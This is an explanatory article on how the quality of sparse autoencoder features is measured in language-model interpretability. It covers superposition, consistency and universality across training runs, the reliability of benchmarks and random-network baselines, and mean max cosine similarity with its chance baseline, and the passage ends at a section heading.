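# Measuring the quality of learned features: consistency and universality across feature sets

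## What is a learned feature, and when do two feature sets agree?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Researchers break the network's internal activity into parts that a person can understand, which in work on language models are usually called features. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of the first. An SAE returns a set of features whether or not they are good, and no single measurement settles their quality. Researchers therefore often use agreement as a substitute. They run the method again, or on a second model, and check whether the same features come back. This check requires a definition of "the same feature", which is harder to give than it sounds.

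### Neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents a token as a list of numbers, the activation vector. A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one thing, which makes the network harder to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 such neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The model also responds clearly to Arabic script, but no single neuron carries that response. It is spread over a weighted combination of neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

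A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in activation space. The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores information along more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that the presence of one property looks like a faint presence of others. Interference is a small problem when each property is rare, because two are seldom present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to fit five properties of differing importance into two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network stored the two most important along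 perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each property absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A property in superposition is also useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite interference, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the theory as mainly a study of how wide a layer must be to allow this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful properties have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. SAEs nevertheless start from the simpler assumption of one direction per property.

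### The sparse autoencoder

On that picture an activation vector is roughly a fixed offset plus a short weighted sum of directions. An SAE learns the directions, together with a rule for how strongly each one is present in a given vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, with the activation vector $x$ of length $d$ and a set of $m$ features, the equations are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

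$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset $b_{dec}$ from the activation vector and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{enc}$, which has one row per feature. Row $i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, and entry $i$ of the product measures how far the shifted activation extends in that vector's direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts the level at which each feature switches on, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is $f$, a list of $m$ feature activations.

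The second line is the decoder, which reconstructs the input. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. The third line is the loss that training minimises, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty). The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens, so only a few decoder vectors contribute to each reconstruction.

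A learned feature is one unit of an SAE, a direction with a rule for when it is active. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead call the unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept it may represent. The full collection from one training run is the feature set, or dictionary, and researchers choose its size $m$ before training. Bricken and colleagues trained sets of 512 to 131,072 features on their 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sets of up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

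Gao and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty. It is an imperfect way of limiting how many features are active, since it shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Their alternative, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

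ReLU and TopK SAEs have the same kind of decoder and differ in the last step of the encoder. Suppose four features have the values 3.1, 0.4, −2.0 and 1.7 before that step. A ReLU SAE turns them into 3.1, 0.4, 0 and 1.7, so three features are active, while a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ gives 3.1, 0, 0 and 1.7. (Implementations often apply a ReLU as well, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does, so that no activation can be negative.) In a ReLU SAE, whether a feature is active on a given vector depends only on its own encoder vector and the biases. In a TopK SAE it also depends on the values of the other features. The second feature above would have been active if the fourth had been 0.3. Several other variants exist, but most comparisons between runs use these two.

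### Why the numbering of features means nothing

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If two SAEs differ only in their seeds, feature 7 of the first need not correspond to feature 7 of the second, because a feature's position in the list is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose show this with a "shuffled" SAE, made by putting the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix (and the entries of $b_{enc}$, if it has them) in a new order and the columns of its decoder matrix in the same new order. Each feature keeps its own encoder and decoder vectors. The reconstruction is a sum over features, so their order doesn't affect it, and the shuffled SAE gives the same output as the original on every input. The loss is also the same, so training does not favor one order over another. Three features can be ordered in six ways, and for 512 features the number of possible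 orders has more than 1,100 digits.

Vector length is a second source of spurious difference. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves the output unchanged. The standard training recipe prevents this by fixing every decoder vector at length one.

These two facts lead to an exact definition of agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two feature sets of the same size as equivalent if some reordering $\sigma$ pairs every feature vector $a_i$ in the first with a vector in the second that lies along the same line:

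$$a_i = \lambda_i\, a'_{\sigma(i)}, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0$$

Two real training runs will not satisfy this condition exactly, so studies measure how close they come, which requires a graded similarity between two features.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity compares directions. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

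For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (8, 6)$, the dot product is 24 + 24 = 48 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine similarity is 48/50 = 0.96. The difference in length does not affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. When all vectors have length one, the cosine equals the dot product. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compute it this way in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They treat two features as a match if they score 0.7 or above, which corresponds to an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

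Cosine similarity between features can be computed from their encoder vectors or their decoder vectors, and the two are not interchangeable. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In his explanation, the encoder vector has to detect the feature without confusing it with similar ones, whereas the decoder vector only has to represent it. A cosine score between two feature sets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vectors were compared.

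Pearson correlation compares behaviour. One runs the same text past both features, writes down the activation of each at every token, and asks whether the two lists rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(q_t - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (q_t - \bar{q})^2}}$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two features' activations at token $t$, and $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are their averages. Suppose the first feature has activations 0, 0, 2, 0, 3 on five tokens and the second has 0, 0, 4, 1, 5. The averages are 1 and 2. The products of the deviations add up to 13 and the squared deviations to 8 and 22, so $r$ = 13/√(8 × 22) ≈ 0.98. The second feature is more active overall and responds weakly to a token on which the first is inactive, but the correlation is high because both features are strongly active on the same tokens. Five tokens are enough to illustrate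 the calculation but too few for a real comparison. Bricken and colleagues computed their correlations over about 41 million tokens.

Computing the cosine requires only the weights of the two SAEs, while computing the correlation also requires text, and the result depends on which text is used. For example, features that separate legal from medical prose may look identical on a sample that contains neither. More importantly, the cosine, unlike the correlation, requires both vectors to be in the same space.

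### One model or two

How two feature sets can be compared depends on what their training runs have in common. In the simplest comparison, both SAEs train on the same layer of the same model and differ only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose used this setup and also kept the training data in the same order, so only the initial weights varied. The two feature sets share an activation space, so the cosine between any feature in one and any in the other is meaningful.

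Two dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model also share a space, but their features can't all be matched one to one. Bricken and colleagues trained sets of 512 and 4,096 features on the same activations. If each feature may have only one partner, at least 3,584 features in the larger set will have none. An unmatched feature doesn't always represent a concept that the smaller set lacks, since a larger set often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature.

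Two different models do not share an activation space. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares several pairs of models, including Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries, and Pythia-160m, whose vectors have 768. No dot product exists between vectors with different numbers of entries. Even when the dimensions match, the axes may not. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a network's word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and obtain an identical model with entirely different axes. If the transformation is a quarter turn in two dimensions, a feature that pointed along (1, 0) now points along (0, 1), so the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0, although the two networks compute exactly the same thing. The mismatch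 also occurs in practice. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, reports that an SAE from one copy fails badly on the activations of another.

The axes are less arbitrary in layers where each axis is a neuron, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, for the same reason that the order of features in an SAE is. Pearson correlation avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the axes, but both models must process the same tokens. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of models with the same tokenizer.

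Agreement between feature sets from the same model is called consistency, and agreement between feature sets from different models is called universality. Usage varies, and the word "seed" can be confusing because the SAE and the language model each have one. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers that had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. This comparison tests universality, though they call it the most minimal version one could hope for. In the preprint of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) conclude that SAEs do not uncover a "universal" set of features, but their evidence concerns consistency because it comes from SAEs trained with different seeds on one model at a time.

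### What agreement is evidence of

If a feature reappears under a new seed, it is not an accident of one set of initial weights. Song and colleagues add that researchers can then reuse their explanation of a feature from one run for its counterpart in the next. A feature that reappears in a different model is also not peculiar to one network. But the runs still share a method, and often data, and Bricken and colleagues concede that a recurring feature might come from the dictionary learning process itself, if that process produces it consistently.

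Two feature sets can also agree on a feature that the network doesn't use. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about what later layers do with them. Activations carry a lot of information about the input text, so a feature could recur because it reflects a regularity in the text, even if nothing downstream depends on it. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires intervening on it by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector, running the rest of the network, and seeing which predictions change.

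## Why is there no single test for good features?

A feature set would be easy to grade against a list of the features the network actually uses, but nobody has such a list for a language model. A low training loss is not a substitute, because a feature set can reconstruct activations from a few active features without explaining anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. Such an SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each one, but it would be a lookup table from which nobody would learn anything about the network.

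A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. Suppose a network represents both "mammal" and "pig". An SAE with one feature for each needs two active features whenever the text mentions a pig. If the mammal feature stays off for pigs, and the pig feature's decoder vector covers both directions, one active feature gives an equally good reconstruction. The second solution is sparser, so it has the lower loss, but its mammal feature has an arbitrary exception. Researchers call this feature absorption. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S is active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason.

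### Anthropic's first attempts

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted a number that could guide their work on SAEs, as the loss on held-out data guides most machine learning. They began with a metric based on information, under which the best feature set minimises the total information in the SAE and the data together, much as a good compression program finds the shortest description of a file.

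Total information failed as a metric because it did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed. Runs with hundreds of active features on an average token could score better than sparser runs if their reconstruction error was low. A full description of an activation vector has to include both the active features and the reconstruction error, so extra features can lower the total information if they reduce the error enough. But hundreds of simultaneously active features are hard for a person to interpret, however small the remaining error is.

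The team fell back on a combination of four signals. They checked by hand whether features made sense, tracked feature density (how many features are ever active, and on what share of tokens), measured reconstruction error, and tried the method on toy models whose true features they knew. Some of these signals were hard to interpret. Several features that made no sense at first turned out to be understandable on closer inspection, and the team knew too little about what densities to expect to treat density as a clear sign of progress.

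"Towards Monosemanticity" sets out three criteria for a successful decomposition. First, people can interpret when each feature is active. Second, they can interpret the feature's effects on later layers, and this interpretation is consistent with the first. Third, the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the language model's loss. Because SAE training ignores later layers, a feature's effects there are independent evidence about it.

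For a single feature, researchers can check the first two criteria quite thoroughly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study, but 81% of the tokens on which one of their features is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The feature makes Arabic tokens more likely in the output, and the model predicts them less well when the feature is removed. But this test was possible because Unicode assigns Arabic characters to fixed blocks, so a program could label every token. The team chose the feature partly for that reason. No such rule identifies text about fantasy games, and nobody can study thousands of features in this much detail, so researchers rely on substitutes that take less work.

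### Reconstruction and sparsity

Most work on improving SAEs compares how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. For reconstruction, researchers use the squared error or a score called loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

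$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is (3.4 − 11)/(3 − 11) = 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues consider good results on this trade-off necessary but not sufficient.

There is direct evidence that they are not sufficient. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random initial decoder vectors. A frozen-encoder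 SAE keeps its random initial encoder vectors and learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a soft-frozen decoder, each vector can change, but its cosine similarity to its initial value must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained each SAE with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of vectors instead of for each vector. The fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the one with a soft-frozen decoder, 57% with a frozen decoder and 48% with a frozen encoder.

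The 79% is less damaging than it looks, because a unit vector whose cosine with its starting position is 0.8 can still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), leaving a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, the figure fell to 69%. The fully frozen versions are the cleaner test, and their much lower scores show that reconstruction depends on what an SAE learns. But an SAE with random directions can still explain more than half of the variance, so a moderately good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful.

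### Explanations written by a language model

Automated explanation scoring replaces the human inspector with a language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, which is typical, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A separate copy of the model then reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

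Features from the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and those from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. The similar scores are not very surprising, because the score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen SAE could learn its encoder freely. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

A high score means that a description predicts when the feature is active. The feature may still have nothing to do with what the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility by applying SAEs to networks that had learned nothing. They took models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five variants of each:

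- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of an embedding at every token

In the control, a word has a different representation each time it appears, so no explanation based on the text should work and the scores should be at chance.

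Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens for each variant. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, with 32 features active per token. They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. Across model sizes and layers, the random networks scored far closer to the trained network than to the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

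An SAE can find features that detect single words even in a random network, and such features are easy to explain. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature in layer 12 is active on the word "trainers", and in a version with randomised weights, a feature in layer 24 is active on "tasks". These features seem to arise because a random network still represents each word consistently, and its weights don't erase the differences between words.

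Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary in trained and random networks. A feature that is active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks. It tended to be lower in random networks, where features did not become more complex with depth. In the largest model, the trained network also had some features that were spread over many tokens and still well explained, which the average score does not show.

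Anyone who reports explanation scores should therefore run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, and treat the margin over that copy as the evidence. The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because networks randomised this way resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained one did. It would also help to compare features of similar entropy, so that a large number of single-word features doesn't obscure the rest. Heap and colleagues criticise the average score, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks. The average score is also an unreliable guide to the quality of an SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very few features and only four active per token had clearly worse reconstruction but similar explanation scores.

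### Tests based on tasks

Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a suite of eight measures, to more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds. The suite includes loss recovered and automated explanation scores, but most of its other tests use concepts people have already labelled. Sparse probing, for example, involves finding the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews, then training a simple classifier on that feature alone. High accuracy means one feature captures the concept well.

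Other tests intervene on features. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that is meant to identify professions but has also learned to rely on gender, removes a few features associated with gender, and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most associated with one class and checks whether classifiers for the other classes are unaffected. RAVEL edits features to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in from France to Japan, and checks that its answer about which language Parisians speak is still French. The two remaining measures cover feature absorption and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

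The measures often rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but do better on absorption and on separating concepts. Larger feature sets generally improve reconstruction and explanation scores, but for most kinds of SAE they make absorption worse and spurious correlations harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues therefore decline to combine the measures into a single score, since the weights would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that the labelled tests cover only a fraction of each SAE's features. If a network uses a concept that nobody has labelled, these tests cannot show whether the SAE learned it.

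Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs also do fairly well on these tests. In sparse probing with a single feature, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE reached 72% accuracy and the one with a frozen decoder reached 69%. With tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a labelled concept by chance. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. They write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. That is too strong, because across models, layers and kinds of SAE, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, although the best frozen version usually scored nearly as well.

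The tests may not be precise enough to measure differences this small. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
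|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, separation of attributes | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single run of the five-dataset test is too imprecise to establish the three-point gap in probing accuracy between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. The 113-dataset version, added to SAEBench later, is much more precise, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests he audited.

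Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation had worse problems than noise. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as SAE training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for a synthetic dataset by giving it the true features, but it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using either test.

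Researchers choosing between two versions of a method need to tell similar SAEs apart, which is difficult even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from random variation. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. Four of the seven scores measured reconstruction, which has the weakest connection to whether features are meaningful.

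### Data with known features

Synthetic data supplies the missing list of true features. Researchers draw directions at random, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation vector, and check which directions an SAE recovers. Chanin's audit used SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark with 16,384 known features. It arranges 10,880 of them in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a text that mentions a pig also mentions a mammal.

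Synthetic data, however realistic, consists of sparse sums of fixed directions because its designers made it that way. Researchers are still trying to find out whether a real network's activations have this form. Success on synthetic data also doesn't reliably carry over to real models. TopK SAEs were by far the best at recovering features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, but on Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK SAEs remained competitive with the trained version, as with other kinds of SAE. Nor can synthetic data validate every test, since automated explanation requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model.

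### The appeal of agreement

Comparing feature sets from separate runs avoids several of these difficulties. It requires only a second feature set, not known true features, labelled concepts or a language model as a judge. It also covers every feature, including those nobody has a name for, whereas explanation scores usually cover a sample of 100 or 200 features and probes cover a limited list of concepts.

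Agreement between feature sets can reveal differences that other measures miss, though sets that agree more may not be better. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens were generally very close to the reference in reconstruction, and probing accuracy was similar at every size. But when they matched features one to one under a strict criterion, only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations had a counterpart in the reference. At 50 million tokens the share was 29%, so most features still had no counterpart even though the two SAEs performed almost equally well on reconstruction and probing.

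## What does mean max cosine similarity measure?

A simple way to turn agreement into a number is to find, for each feature in one set, the most similar feature in the other, and then average the similarities. Researchers call the result the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). From set $A$ to set $B$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b)$$

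where $|A|$ is the number of features in $A$. The maximum compares one feature $a$ with every feature in $B$ and keeps the highest cosine, and the sum and division average these values over $A$. Researchers usually compute the cosines from decoder vectors. The arbitrary numbering of features causes no trouble, because the nearest feature counts wherever it is in the list. A score of 1 means that every feature in $A$ points in exactly the same direction as some feature in $B$.

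### From known features to larger dictionaries

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, used MMCS to test whether SAEs recover true features, starting with toy data. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, then made each artificial activation vector by summing about five of them with random weights. After training ReLU SAEs on these vectors, they computed MMCS from the true features to the learned ones.

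Reconstruction error could not show whether an SAE had found the true features, because an SAE with too weak an L1 penalty reconstructed the data well and still missed them. MMCS was high when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3, and it stayed high when the SAE had up to eight times as many features as the data. The extra features did little to lower MMCS because it averages over the true features and counts only the best match for each. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated these experiments with public code.

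A language model's true features are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues measured MMCS from a smaller learned dictionary to a larger one instead. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two separately trained dictionaries should agree only if both have found the true features.

This reasoning gives a way to find the right dictionary size. If both dictionaries have as many features as the data, both learn the true features and the score is close to 1. If the smaller dictionary is too small, it has to learn mixtures of features, or only the most common ones, which lowers the score. If only the larger dictionary is too large, its extra features either duplicate others or are dead (never active). These don't affect the score, because it uses only the closest match for each feature in the smaller dictionary. But if the smaller dictionary is also too large,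 its extra features lower the average because they have no close matches in the larger one. The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and on the toy data it did.

The argument assumes that wrong dictionaries are wrong in different ways. Feature absorption is a counterexample. The training loss rewards absorption, so two SAEs could absorb the same feature and share the same error.

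The results on a real model were much less clear. Sharkey and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 102,400 features on a layer with 1,024 neurons in a 31-million-parameter language model. MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, and they could not confidently identify the right dictionary size. In a later comment on the post, one of them strongly suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) describes a follow-up on a tiny model, with 64 neurons in the layer studied, where the plots looked much more like those for toy data.

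It is hard to judge whether 0.4 is a poor score without knowing how MMCS behaves, which is easiest to see in two dimensions.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose set $A$ has features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and set $B$ has features at 0, 10 and 90 degrees. Each feature's best match is the feature in the other set that makes the smallest angle with it.

| Feature | Nearest feature in the other set | Angle between them | Cosine |
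|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | B, 0° | 0° | 1.000 |
| A, 60° | B, 90° | 30° | 0.866 |
| A, 120° | B, 90° | 30° | 0.866 |
| B, 0° | A, 0° | 0° | 1.000 |
| B, 10° | A, 0° | 10° | 0.985 |
| B, 90° | A, 60° or 120° | 30° | 0.866 |

The MMCS from $A$ to $B$ is 0.911, the average of the first three cosines. The MMCS from $B$ to $A$ is 0.950, the average of the last three. Since the two differ, a reported score is ambiguous unless the direction is clear. *Group-SAE* (2024), which compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that serve several layers at once, states that it measures MMCS from the ordinary SAEs to the shared ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions, which would give 0.930 here.

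Two features of $A$, at 60 and 120 degrees, share the partner at 90 degrees. They are 60 degrees apart and may well represent different things, but MMCS counts $B$'s only feature in that region as a good match for both. Sharing also occurs in real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares a set of 1,536 features with a set of 768, both trained on GPT-2, and classifies 657 features of the larger set as having low similarity to every feature in the smaller one. The remaining 879 features have at most 768 partners, so some of them must share.

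One remedy is to allow each feature only one partner, though Paulo and Belrose found that this made little difference for two SAEs of equal size. Another is to count only mutual nearest neighbours, as *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) does. Under that rule, $B$'s feature at 10 degrees has no match, because its nearest neighbour, $A$'s feature at 0 degrees, is closer to $B$'s feature at 0 degrees.

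Adding features to $B$ can raise the score from $A$ to $B$ but never lower it, because a new feature either becomes the best match for some feature in $A$ or has no effect. For example, adding a fourth feature at 60 degrees raises the score from 0.911 to 0.955. Adding one at 30 degrees instead leaves it at 0.911, while the score from $B$ to $A$ falls from 0.950 to 0.929 because the new feature has no close match in $A$. In an extreme case, a set of 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart is within 5 degrees of everything in the plane, so any set $A$ would score at least 0.996 against it.

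### The score of random directions

Even unrelated feature sets get a positive score, because MMCS takes each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other set. In the plane, three random directions score 6/π² ≈ 0.61 on average against three others, so the 0.911 above is less impressive than it looks. The average score for unrelated sets is called the chance baseline, and it is usually much lower in higher dimensions.

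To derive it, fix one feature vector and draw a second direction at random in $d$ dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$. For the cosine $t = \cos\theta$, this becomes

$$f(t) \propto (1 - t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and its distribution is close to normal when $d$ is large. With 128 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.088, so a single random direction will rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with the fixed vector.

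A set $B$ with $n$ features gives $n$ chances of a high cosine. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of one cosine, the largest of $n$ independent ones is below $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$. Its typical value is near the point that one draw in $n$ exceeds, where $n(1 - F(x)) = 1$. Approximating the upper tail of the normal distribution by $e^{-dx^2/2}$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$x \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

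The baseline rises very slowly with the number of features and falls faster with the dimension. For $n$ = 8,192 and $d$ = 128, the formula gives 0.38, which is somewhat too high because the approximation overstates the tail. The values below use the exact density of the cosine. They are new calculations for comparison, not published results.

| Features in $B$ | Dimensions | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
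| 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.25 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 0.33 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 0.23 |
| 102,400 | 1,024 | 0.14 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.07 |

The table omits the size of $A$ because averaging over more features makes the score less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a baseline the same way and reports that it is within 0.03% of simulated values.

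The table shows why raw scores from different settings are not comparable. A score of 0.33 is no better than chance for 8,192 features in 128 dimensions, but it is almost five times the chance baseline for 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions. Enlarging $B$ from 256 to 8,192 features in 128 dimensions raises the score from 0.25 to 0.33 even when both sets contain only random directions.

Chance similarity affects the common threshold of 0.7 for calling two features the same much less than it affects the average. The probability that at least one of three random directions in the plane has a similarity of at least 0.7 with a given feature is 58%, but for 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions it is about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

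These figures assume that every direction is equally likely. Learned features may instead concentrate in the directions along which activations vary most, which would make accidental matches closer. If 8,192 features were spread evenly over only 64 of the 128 dimensions, the baseline would be about 0.45 instead of 0.33. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that pairs of decoder vectors were slightly more likely than pairs of random vectors to have a high cosine, which is some evidence that directions are not all equally likely. A stricter baseline would use random directions with the same overall spread as the learned ones.

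A baseline also helps when the true features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. Each active neuron adds a fixed 256-dimensional vector to the layer's output, so the vectors the SAE should recover are known. MMCS from these vectors to the SAE's decoder vectors was 0.465, while random directions would score about 0.23. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709. The SAE's score is above chance but closer to chance than to full recovery, even though the SAE had the right number of features and the right number active.

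### Two peaks near 0.3 and 1

A low average can mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that some features have excellent matches while the rest have none. The second was true in the early experiments on small language models.

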